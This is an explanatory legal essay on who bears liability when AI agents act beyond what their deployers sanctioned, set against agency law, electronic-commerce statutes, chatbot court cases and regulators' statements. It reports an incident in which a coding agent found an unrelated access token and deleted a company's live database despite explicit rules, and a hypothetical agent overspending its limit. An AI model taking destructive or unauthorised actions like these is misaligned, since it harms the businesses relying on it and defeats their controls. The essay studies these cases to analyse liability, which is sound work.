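# Legal authority of AI agents acting beyond what their principals sanctioned

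## Agency law and AI agents: the background

Agency law governs situations in which one person acts for another, such as a sales assistant who takes a customer's money, a broker who buys shares for a client or a director who signs a lease for a company. It determines when their acts count as those of the person or business they act for. It normally involves three parties. The principal is the person or business for whom someone acts. The legal agent is the person who has agreed to act for the principal, under the principal's control. The third party is whoever deals with the legal agent, such as the customer or the landlord.

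AI agents now do some of the same work. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as ordering goods, paying invoices or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. The person or business that uses the software is its deployer, and is in the position of a principal. The company that builds or supplies it is its developer. Sometimes the software does things the deployer did not sanction, such as overspending, deleting records or promising a customer a refund that nobody meant to offer. Agency law seems the natural place to look for rules on who bears the consequences.

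The shared word "agent" makes agency law seem to fit AI agents better than it does. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, point out that for computer scientists an agent is a tool that extends what its user can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality, which is the principal's standing to hold rights and owe duties. The term was already causing confusion in 1897, when Lord Herschell said in the House of Lords, "No word is more commonly and constantly abused than the word 'agent,'" a remark quoted by Kolt (2026) in *Governing AI Agents*.

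### How one person comes to bind another

A promise normally binds only the person who made it, but agency is the main exception. A legal agent can sign a contract that leaves the principal owing money to a stranger. If the legal agent had authority and the stranger knew who the principal was, the contract is between the principal and the stranger alone. Companies could not operate without agency. *The Essential Roles of Agency Law* (Rauterberg, 2020) quotes the US Supreme Court's observation that corporations "cannot do anything at all" apart from the people who own, run and work for them.

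Desai and Riedl defend letting legal agents bind their principals by imagining the opposite rule, under which principals could keep the profitable contracts their legal agents made and disown the bad ones. Third parties would then have no reason to rely on anyone who claimed to act for somebody else, and principals would lose the main advantage of having legal agents, which is getting more done than they could alone.

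Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011) builds a general theory on a similar idea. Dalley treats hiring someone to act as a kind of technology that multiplies what a person can do. Without agency law, the consequences of the legal agent's acts would fall on the legal agent or on bystanders. Agency law assigns them to the principal, who chose to use the technology. The principal bears the foreseeable costs of that choice, including some costs of unauthorised acts, and in return keeps the benefits.

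Rauterberg argues that most of agency law consists of default terms that the parties could have written into a contract themselves. He emphasizes the one rule they could not have created by contract, which binds third parties and attributes one person's acts to another while keeping the two people's assets separate. Under this rule, when a manager signs for a firm, the firm's creditors cannot take the manager's house, and the manager's own creditors cannot seize the firm's warehouse.

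Dalley's reasoning carries over fairly easily when software replaces the legal agent, since a business that chooses to act through a program has made the same sort of choice as one that hires a buyer. However, Dalley's own definition of a legal agent requires a person who has agreed to act. Rauterberg's reasoning about assets applies much less, because a program has no assets of its own.

The standard US definition of agency comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006). Restatements summarize the common law, which judges develop case by case. They are not statutes, but US courts often follow them. Section 1.01 defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, meaning the legal agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit. The relationship arises when one person (the principal) "manifests assent" to another person (the agent) acting "on the principal's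 behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees. The details vary between common-law countries, including England, but the basic doctrines are similar.

An agency relationship requires assent on both sides, action on the principal's behalf, and the principal's right of control. Without that right, paying for an activity or profiting from it does not make someone a principal. DeMott illustrates the control requirement in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* with *Batzel v. Smith*, a 2003 US appeals court decision. A website operator had posted an email accusing a woman of owning looted paintings, and she sued both the operator and the site's commercial sponsor. The sponsor had paid the operator $8,000 and presumably hoped to gain from the sponsorship. But the sponsorship agreement gave it no right to control what the operator published, so the operator was not its legal agent and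 the sponsor was not liable for the posting.

Once the relationship exists, the legal agent's power to change the principal's legal position depends on authority. Actual authority binds the principal to acts that the legal agent reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, the principal wants. Apparent authority binds the principal to acts that a third party reasonably believes the principal has authorised, if that belief is traceable to the principal. Ratification binds the principal to an act that was unauthorised at the time but that the principal later approves. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that the effect is the same as if the authority had existed when the legal agent acted.

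### Why a computer program cannot be a legal agent

Section 1.01 refers to one "person" and another "person", and a program is not a legal person. In a comment to section 1.04, which Kolt quotes, the Restatement's drafters state that a program can be neither a principal nor an agent at common law, and add: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." The textbook writer Kleinberger (2011) takes the same position, even for a program that operates between two parties as an intermediary would.

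DeMott, who led the drafting as Reporter, explains that a principal or legal agent must be able to hold legal rights and owe legal obligations. Companies and governments can do so, but programs cannot, so the common law classes programs with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. Even a ship, which maritime law sometimes holds liable in its own name, does not appoint or control the lawyer who defends it.

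Whether someone can be a legal agent has little to do with ability. A minor can usually serve as one, and can even bind an adult principal to a contract that would not bind the minor. An AI agent may well negotiate better than a fifteen-year-old, but it lacks the legal standing that the fifteen-year-old has. Improving the software does not by itself bring it any closer to meeting the legal definition of an agent.

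An AI agent can work on a deployer's behalf, and the deployer can usually instruct it and switch it off, so it at least roughly meets two parts of the legal definition of agency. But the definition also requires the agent to assent to the arrangement, and Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot enter a consensual relationship with a human. A person who says "I'll take care of it" would take on duties of loyalty and obedience, but it is hard to see who would owe those duties when a model produces the same words.

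US legislation on electronic commerce agrees with the Restatement. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for the US states, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers transactions without human review. But its definition of a "person" excludes such programs, and its official commentary describes them as tools of whoever uses them. An employer can sometimes escape liability if an employee was on what lawyers call a "frolic", a private errand outside the job. DeMott concludes that a malfunctioning program is not on a frolic, even if it malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user expected.

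Kolt calls it the "apparent consensus" that AI agents cannot be legal agents, but notes two weaknesses. The comment's words "at present" suggest that the drafters thought technology might one day call for a different rule, and the drafters cited only one article in support while passing over earlier scholarship that disagreed. They were also writing nearly two decades before OpenAI released its first AI agent, Operator, in January 2025. None of this changes the current rule, and the comment remains the usual starting point for US lawyers.

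Lack of personhood also has a financial consequence. According to Rauterberg, a legal person can make contracts, own property, sue and be sued. An AI agent can do none of these in its own right. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) report in *Law at the Speed of AI* that no legal system has yet given personhood to an AI system. The nearest thing they find is the recognition that Wyoming and the Marshall Islands give to "decentralised autonomous organisations", which run partly on code, but there the legal person is the organisation, not the software. When Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements, the tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and rejected it.

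A human agent who exceeds their authority can be liable for the resulting loss. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an assistant who may spend up to $100 on a delivery and spends $150. If the extra spending was outside the assistant's authority, the assistant owes the $50 difference. That rule compensates the principal and gives the assistant a reason to check before paying. An AI agent has no money to cover an overspend and no fear of a lawsuit, so the deployer, the developer or the third party must bear the loss.

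### Four separate questions

The common question of who is "responsible" for what an AI agent did is too imprecise to be very useful. Blycha and colleagues divide the legal position after each act into six elements, from the identity of the person behind the AI agent to the enforceability of the resulting rights. For acts that went beyond what a deployer sanctioned, four questions matter most, and a good deal of confusion comes from answering one as if it were another.

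The rules of authority and ratification govern whether a contract binds the deployer to the third party who thought they had a deal. If it does, the deployer must perform or pay damages, however sensible the instructions it gave the software.

If an AI agent wipes a stranger's files or sends out a defamatory message, there is no contract with the victim, so the victim's claim lies in tort, the law of civil wrongs. Agency law is relevant through vicarious liability, which makes one person liable for a wrong that another committed, as an employer is for an employee's careless driving on the job. Rauterberg regards that doctrine as essentially part of tort law. It also fits software poorly, because it presupposes a second person who did the wrong. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a start-up whose human founder staffs it entirely with AI agents, and lists the difficulty of holding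 the founder vicariously liable among the obstacles to applying existing law.

The third party may not care whether the deployer or the developer bears the loss, so long as somebody pays. For the deployer, this can matter more than anything else, and it often depends first on the developer's terms of service. Desai and Riedl expect those terms to follow the usual pattern for software and disclaim any promise that the product will work perfectly.

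Some acts have legal effect only if a particular person performs them. A witness, for example, cannot send someone else to swear to what the witness saw. Under section 3.04(3) of the Restatement, if the law does not allow a person to delegate an act, a legal agent's performance of it does not count as performance by the principal. An AI agent's act may therefore have no legal effect even if the deployer authorized exactly that act in writing.

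The answers can differ for a single event. A deployer might escape a contract and still have to pay for damage, or might have to honour a contract and then recover the money from the developer. Blycha and colleagues quote the registration statement that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed in November 2026 before its public share offering. On contracts, Anthropic called it "unclear" whether, and when, an AI agent's actions could create binding obligations for the user or the deploying business. It warned separately that it might itself face claims for harm from its AI agents' autonomous actions, "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". This second risk raises the questions of who pays for harm and how the developer and customer divide the cost.

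### The coffee order

In a simple hypothetical case, a coffee wholesaler uses an AI agent to buy beans. The AI agent may spend up to $10,000 on an order and must ask a human at the company before spending more. A supplier offers a bulk discount, and the AI agent orders $40,000 of beans to get it without asking anyone.

Before advising either side, a lawyer would want to know whether the supplier knew about the $10,000 limit and whether the wholesaler had paid for oversized orders before. The lawyer would also want to know what the wholesaler's staff did when they found out about this order, and what the developer had promised about the software staying within spending limits.

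Which of those facts matter most depends on how the law classifies the AI agent, and there are three main views. One treats the AI agent as a tool, like DeMott's fax machine, so the deployer answers for everything it does. Another would apply agency law as if the software were a human legal agent with limited authority. An article in Communications of the ACM defended this approach as a way to protect both the people who use such programs and the people who deal with them. The third applies tort and product liability law, so liability depends on who was careless and whether the product was defective.

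## The view that an AI agent is a tool and its deployer answers for all it does

If the coffee wholesaler's AI agent is a tool, the $40,000 order is the wholesaler's own, and the wholesaler must take the beans or pay damages. It sent the order through software, as it might have sent it by fax, and the $10,000 limit was a setting on its own equipment. The software's authority is not at issue, because authority is something one person gives another, and the wholesaler is the only person on its side of the deal.

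The best argument for so strict a rule is that the wholesaler was better able than the supplier to prevent the loss. The wholesaler chose to buy through software because it expected to benefit. It could also have limited the software in ways that did not depend on the model following instructions, for example by telling its bank to refuse payments above $10,000. The supplier, which could not set such limits, received an order in the wholesaler's name, from the wholesaler's account, and could not see the instructions behind it. Dalley's argument that principals should bear the foreseeable costs of acting through others seems at least as strong here as it is for human agents, since the wholesaler could sue a human buyer who overspent but cannot sue the software.

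On this view, deployers also cannot excuse harm by saying that the agent went rogue. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent hit a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in about nine seconds, the storage volume that held the company's live database. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but the token it found allowed it to delete live data, and the cloud platform asked for no confirmation. Brinsa argues that people gave the software the power to do damage, and on the tool view that is enough to make the deletion their act.

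Courts reasoned this way decades before AI agents existed. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, a 1972 US appeals court decision, a driver let his insurance lapse and paid the overdue premium only after he killed a pedestrian. The insurer's computer reinstated the policy anyway, and the court held the insurer to it: "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), an English case about a car park's ticket machine, Lord Denning treated the owner as making an offer to each driver by presenting the machine as ready to take money, although no employee took part.

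*Bockhorst* relied on the premise that a computer does only what its programmers direct it to do. That premise no longer holds, because an AI agent that breaks a written spending rule is not following directions in that sense. The tool view must therefore now rest on the deployer's decision to use the software rather than on the deployer's instructions. That basis is defensible but broader, because it makes deployers answer for acts they expressly forbade.

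### Statutes on automated contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is the main US statute on contracts made by software, and every state except New York has adopted it. Under section 14, the programs that section 2 calls "electronic agents" can form contracts with one another or with a human, even if nobody knew what the programs had agreed. According to the official comment, the intention a contract requires comes from the programming and use of the machine. A deployer therefore cannot escape a contract merely by showing that no human at the company intended it.

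Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person "if it was the act of the person", and the comment counts the acts of a person's electronic agent as that person's own. In one of the comment's examples, which is close to the coffee order, a computer issues a purchase order in its owner's name after receiving stock information within particular parameters. But that computer is working as its owner intended, so the example does not cover a program that buys outside its parameters. The wording of section 9 does not help much either, because the wholesaler's complaint is precisely that the order was not its act.

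The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is the statute most often cited for the tool view. Its comment on section 2 treats electronic agents as tools because a tool has no will of its own. The comment also warns that this premise could stop being true, since artificial intelligence might one day produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". It leaves the courts to read the definition of an electronic agent accordingly if that happens.

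The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 uses nearly the same definition of an electronic agent. It prevents anyone from denying a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, provided the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie considers the definition broad enough for modern AI agents and reads the proviso as leaving courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. That seems right, because E-SIGN removes an objection to automated contracts but leaves the question of who is bound to other law.

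The most developed rules are in the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, it attributes an action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. This default rule expresses the tool view, and it avoids UETA's circularity because it depends on use, a fact that a court can find.

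Under article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, however, the other party cannot rely on an action if the person to whom it is attributed could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that this person did not expect it. A supplier that received an order for four million bags of coffee from a corner shop would probably be unable to enforce it. The $40,000 order is a much harder case, since wholesalers do buy in bulk and software does sometimes overspend. Article 8 applies only after article 7 has attributed the action to the deployer, so even under the model law, attribution does not settle whether the deployer is bound.

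### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, a statute in force since January 2026, takes a similar approach to claims for harm. Defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 leaves other defences intact. A defendant may still present evidence about causation (whether the AI caused the harm at all), foreseeability, and comparative fault, which in California allows a court to divide the damages according to each party's share of the blame. AB 316 also creates no new right to sue. A plaintiff whose files an AI agent has deleted must still establish a ground of liability, such as the defendant's carelessness or a defect in the product.

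AB 316 bars a deployer from pleading that its AI agent acted by itself, but the deployer can still plead that no reasonable business would have foreseen what the agent did. Much of the evidence would be the same, though a claimant can reply that the deployer ought to have foreseen the agent's conduct, and each well-publicised incident strengthens that reply. Baker McKenzie reads the statute as rejecting the idea that autonomy by itself breaks the chain of accountability, which is a narrower claim than that the deployer answers for everything. The statute also concerns harm, so it is doubtful that it applies to a contract dispute, such as a wholesaler's refusal to pay for beans.

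### Three chatbots in court

The best-known decision for the tool view is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to another page of the site with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew, and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

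The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity, treating it as part of Air Canada's website and the airline as responsible for everything on the site. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, the tort of carelessly giving someone false information on which they reasonably rely. Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had to pay C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal did not decide that the chatbot had authority to offer a refund, or that Air Canada had contracted to give one. Because the claim depended on a lack of reasonable care, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have avoided liability for the same false information.

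*Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that a German court has gone further. On 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot booked appointments and answered questions. The chatbot had described the clinic's two managing directors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, titles neither doctor held. The clinic shut the chatbot down but gave no formal undertaking to stop making such statements, so the court ordered it to stop. The court held that the false answers were the clinic's own misleading commercial acts under German unfair competition law. It refused to treat the chatbot as a "third party" because the chatbot formed part of the clinic's business organisation. Correct programming was no defence, even if the chatbot had learned only from accurate data.

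Hamm differs from *Moffatt* on the second point, because the clinic would have lost even if it had taken care in advance. But the court only ordered the clinic to stop, and courts often grant such orders without proof of fault, in cases where they would not award damages. The judgment was also not final on 4 June 2026. The Hamm judges had given leave to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, because they thought the attribution of a chatbot's false statements was an important question.

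The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result. *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) reports that a man named Liang was looking up universities for a sibling in June 2025 when a chatbot gave the wrong location for a main campus. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the error, promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

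The court dismissed the claim. It held that the promise was not an offer from the company, because AI lacks the capacity to hold civil rights and so cannot make a legally recognised expression of intent. It also found that the developer, which had published user agreements and warnings about inaccuracy, was not at fault for the false information. Neither side appealed.

All three bodies declined to treat the chatbot as a person, but they drew contrary conclusions. Those in British Columbia and Hamm concluded that the chatbot's words were therefore the business's own, while the one in Hangzhou concluded that the promise was therefore nobody's. UETA's drafters avoided the Hangzhou result by locating the intention in the programming and use of the machine, and theirs seems the better answer for a business that uses a chatbot to handle customers' refunds. Liang's case was different because the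 defendant had developed a general-purpose chatbot and was not using it to negotiate compensation. Few users, moreover, would take seriously a promise to bet 100,000 yuan on the location of a campus.

None of the three cases concerned an AI agent that made a purchase or signed a contract beyond its limits. *Moffatt* and the Hamm judgment held businesses responsible for the accuracy of information the public received from their software, but did not go as far as requiring a deployer to perform every contract its software makes.

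### The regulators

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), stated the tool view plainly at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, quotes him as saying that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as if they were people, which he regarded as a way for companies to avoid liability. He saw no need for new laws yet.

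Taken literally, the remark covers a tool that does what it was told, but the difficult cases are those in which it does something else. Ferguson answered that where AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed it carrying out its instructions. If that is generally true, unsanctioned acts are rarer than they appear, and many apparent ones are cases of careless instruction. The PocketOS case fits his account poorly, because the AI agent there broke its written rules while staying within the access it had.

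It is also unclear whom Ferguson would hold responsible. Hennis (2026) notes in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* that Reuters understood Ferguson to mean developers who instruct AI agents, but argues that the reasoning applies to whoever gave the instruction, which is often a team at the deploying business. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress the same month that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both men treat the software as merely a product of human choices, but Bessent would hold the developer liable, whereas lawyers who take the tool view usually assign liability to the deployer. Calling an AI agent a tool does not establish whose tool it is, since its behaviour depends on the developer's settings, the deployer's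 permissions and the user's request together.

Ferguson's remarks are not law, as Brinsa points out, and his record suggests a narrower position than the quotation does. In 2024 he dissented from the FTC's case against Rytr, a company whose AI writing service could generate fake consumer reviews. He thought a provider should not be liable for a product that customers could misuse unless it knew or had reason to know that they would. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

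The UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators coordinate their work on digital services through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for individual consumers. It sets out how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to these products and how the four regulators will work together as use grows. On 16 November the DRCF sent ministers a letter about what the regulators expect of firms that bring such products to market (DRCF, 2026).

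The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the DRCF member that enforces consumer law, had issued more specific guidance in March. Under its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent even if another company designed or supplied it, and a breach of consumer law can bring a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. A believer in the tool view would want this result, but would not want the CMA to tell businesses that they answer for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does". The regulators don't seem attached to the word "tool". DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* describes the technology as a shift away from AI as a tool, towards AI that acts on behalf of users.

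Personal AI agents also weaken the argument from control. A consumer who uses one to shop is its deployer, so a rule that the deployer answers for everything would make the consumer pay for whatever the agent bought. CMA (2026) addressed this situation on 24 November, when Meta launched its personal AI agent, Muse, in the UK. The regulator observed that suppliers will always know far more than their customers about how such products work and how they can fail. It said that suppliers' terms should contain no surprises about who is responsible if something goes wrong, and that consumers must be able to control the software easily. Meta changed its terms after talks with the CMA. A coffee wholesaler with a finance department can reasonably be expected to set a hard spending cap, but this is less clearly true of someone who has just installed a shopping assistant.

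### What attribution leaves undecided

Attributing an AI agent's acts to its deployer works poorly under laws that depend on a state of mind. The main US statute against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. If an agent breaks into a stranger's server while pursuing a harmless task, the tool view makes the break-in the deployer's act, but the deployer did not intend it, and the law does not recognise intention in software. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised this problem before a US Senate subcommittee in the autumn of 2026, although Ohm agrees that AI agents do not act independently of their creators. Stanciuc quotes another law professor, Gabriel Weil, warning that AI agents might do what would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

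Amazon's suit against Perplexity, under the same statute, also tests the tool view. Perplexity developed an AI browser agent that shopped on Amazon's site through customers' own accounts. If the agent is only the customer's tool, its visit should count as the customer's visit, and the customer has permission to be there. At an early stage of the case, a federal district court was not persuaded that an AI agent necessarily inherits its user's authorisation, and it granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The injunction was on hold pending an appeal when Baker McKenzie described the case. The court may turn out to be wrong, but it treated the difference between a person and that person's software as legally important, which the tool view in its pure form denies.

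In contract law, the hardest case for the tool view is a supplier that knew about the $10,000 limit. If a human buyer had placed the order, the wholesaler could refuse it, because a third party that knows a legal agent lacks authority cannot claim to have relied on that authority. Under the tool view, however, the order for beans is the wholesaler's own act, so the supplier's knowledge of a limit the wholesaler had set for itself would seem not to matter. Similarly, someone who tells a shopkeeper that they mean to spend no more than $100 and then buys a $400 coat has still bought the coat.

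A defender of the view can reply that attribution was never meant to settle this question. Under the second part of section 9 of UETA, the effect of an attributed record depends on the context, any agreement between the parties and the rest of the law. Ordinary contract law then determines that effect. If the wholesaler had told the supplier that orders above $10,000 needed human confirmation, it had placed a condition on its own offers, and an unconfirmed order above that amount was not an offer the supplier could accept. This reply seems complete where the wholesaler itself announced the limit.

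It is less convincing where the supplier learned of the limit some other way, perhaps from a former employee. The defender then has to turn to the law of mistake. In the English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The buyers must have realised the error, so the court refused to hold the sellers to the quoted price. The $40,000 order contains no such obvious error. The price was good, the beans were useful, and the supplier might honestly have supposed that the wholesaler would be pleased. It is also hard to say who was mistaken, since nobody at the wholesaler had thought about the order.

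Under UNCITRAL's article 8, the test is what the deployer could reasonably have expected, so a court need not find a person who was mistaken. But a wholesaler that knew such software sometimes overspends might fail that test, even against a supplier that knew the spending limit. Under the rule for human agents, the supplier's knowledge would normally defeat its claim, so on these facts the wholesaler is better off if the law treats its software like a human buyer.

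## The view that agency law should apply to AI agents by analogy

A supplier that knew about the $10,000 limit could have prevented the dispute over the coffee order with one phone call. Agency law gives the supplier a reason to make that call, because its claim would fail if it knew about the limit. Supporters of the analogy want to apply the same rule to software, along with at least some of the other rules on representatives who exceed their instructions.

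Under those rules, the outcome of the coffee order would depend on what each side knew and did. A supplier that knew of the limit would have no contract. If the supplier did not know, and the wholesaler had always paid for oversized orders before, the supplier could reasonably assume that the wholesaler approved of this one too, and the wholesaler would have to pay. If the wholesaler had done nothing to suggest that its software could place orders of this size, it could refuse the beans, unless its managers learned what had happened and decided to sell them anyway. Under the pure tool view, the wholesaler would have to pay in all of these cases.

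Judges developed these rules for principals who cannot watch their representatives constantly and for outsiders who cannot see a representative's instructions. Both problems arise with AI agents. The rules also give both sides a reason to be careful. A deployer gains protection by telling its suppliers about a spending limit, but gradually loses it by paying without objection for whatever its software buys. Suppliers have a reason to ask about orders that seem odd.

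A human agent can be directly liable for an unauthorised act, as the law firm Venable points out in *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*. Software cannot share the loss in this way, so only part of agency law can apply to AI agents by analogy. Supporters of the analogy disagree about how much of the law carries over.

### How much of agency law to borrow

The boldest version comes from Samir Chopra and Laurence White, whose book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) is, in Kolt's view, the most comprehensive treatment of the subject. They propose that the law recognise some programs as the legal agents of their users, without making the programs legal persons. Roman law offers a grim precedent, since slaves had no legal personality but could make contracts for which their masters were liable. Roman law often capped the master's liability at the value of a fund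 the slave managed. A prepaid account for an AI agent would be a rough modern equivalent, if suppliers knew they could claim no more than the balance.

Lauren Henry Scholz's *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) makes a narrower proposal. It would treat algorithms that negotiate or fill in contract terms as "constructive agents" for the purpose of contract formation. "Constructive" means that courts treat something as if it were so for a particular purpose, whether or not it is. Under this proposal, a company that lets an algorithm choose its terms can be bound by the result even if nobody at the company could have predicted it. The proposal requires much less of the software than full agency would, and a court could adopt it without deciding whether a program can be loyal to anyone.

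In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, the AI policy writer Dean Ball starts from the premise that nobody can design a complete legal framework for AI agents in advance. He would instead have judges adapt the common law, which has dealt with badly behaved representatives for centuries, one dispute at a time. His starting rule is that users are responsible for what their AI does, including crimes it commits on their behalf, unless it "wildly violates" the scope of its employment. The user agreement, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the user's own requests would define that scope. A user who asks for a flight would be responsible for a bad booking, but presumably not for a plan to kidnap an airline executive's son in exchange for tickets.

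Ball calls this a "tool-based agency law framework", and it would probably give the same result as the tool view for the coffee order. Spending $40,000 instead of $10,000 on useful beans is a serious breach of instructions, but it isn't wild. Traditional agency law can release a principal from a contract for a much smaller breach. A legal agent who exceeds a limit by one dollar has acted without actual authority, and the third party must then rely on some other rule to bind the principal. Ball's test seems to suit contracts less well than crimes and injuries, where courts already distinguish an employee's bad work from a private errand.

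Kolt uses agency law more modestly, to identify problems. One of his examples is an instruction to an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the AI agent may use, what it must report, when it must ask for consent or whether it may pass work to other agents. Kolt groups such problems under four headings, which also apply to human agents such as estate agents: the agent knows more than the principal, has discretion, may not be loyal, and may hand the work to someone else.

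The usual remedies for human agents are well-designed incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement. Kolt doubts that these will work well for software that acts at great speed and scale and makes decisions that are hard to interpret. A commission gives an estate agent a reason to get a good price, but the equivalent for a model is unclear. His article gives deployers a good account of what they need to guard against, but it doesn't give a court a way to decide whether the wholesaler must pay for the beans.

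Desai and Riedl go further and think that applying agency law directly is the wrong way to manage AI agents. They worry that it helps people who want to claim that software is conscious or has human-level general intelligence. They instead treat agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look to software engineering for the solutions. Their main example is the application programming interface, or API, the set of requests that one program will accept from another. A human buyer with a $10,000 limit can still sign an order for $40,000, and the law can only deal with the consequences afterwards. But an AI agent cannot make that payment if the wholesaler's payment service rejects any request above $10,000.

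That is an advantage over legal discipline, and it doesn't depend on the software being deterred by lawsuits. But it works only if someone builds the limit into the interface and the AI agent uses that interface. At PocketOS, the cloud platform accepted the request to delete the company's data without asking for confirmation. Many AI agents also work through ordinary web pages, where they type, click and scroll as a person would, so they may reach the checkout of a shop that offers them no API.

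### Developers as shadow principals

Desai and Riedl also found that computer science has no real counterpart to the duty of loyalty or the rules on conflicts of interest. They want developers to include both in alignment training, which aims to make a model act on intended values. This would help only if the developer's own interests did not conflict with loyalty to the principal.

Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that developers have a persistent and extensive influence on what an AI agent does, even while it supposedly acts for its user. This influence is incomplete, because users give instructions too, and it is mostly hidden from users. Lee calls developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law currently lacks adequate tools for dealing with them.

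The wholesaler chose the spending limit, for example, but the developer's training may largely determine whether the AI agent stops to ask before exceeding it. One developer might prefer software that rarely interrupts its users, because customers like it better. Another might steer purchases towards suppliers that pay it a fee. Agency law has rules for a human broker who secretly serves two clients, but those rules require the broker to disclose the conflict and let the clients sue if the broker does not. Software cannot owe a duty to disclose, and the developer may never have agreed to act for the wholesaler.

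The developer does not fit the definition of a principal well either. Unlike the website sponsor in *Batzel*, it has plenty of control over the software, but the software is not buying the beans on its behalf. Lee concludes that agency law should be adapted rather than abandoned. The argument also creates difficulties for the tool view, since the developer has continuing influence over what the software does, while the maker of a fax machine has none over what its customers send.

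### Amazon v. Perplexity

The injunction Amazon won against Perplexity no longer stands. Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its Comet browser was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Perplexity had likely broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the order never took effect because stays suspended it during the appeal.

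Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 appeals court decision. Power Ventures had gathered data from Facebook with the consent of Facebook's users, and continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power Ventures needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. On that reasoning, Perplexity was like a friend whom a customer sends to a shop that has banned the friend, and the customer's own right to shop there does not give the friend permission to enter.

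The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August the court vacated the injunction, for reasons set out in Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as referring to a person. They treated Perplexity's AI agent, the Assistant, as a tool, so the person accessing Amazon's computers had to be either the user or Perplexity, and the court decided it was the user.

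It did so because of how the software works. Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. Receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not count as entering Amazon's computers. The California claim failed for the same reason.

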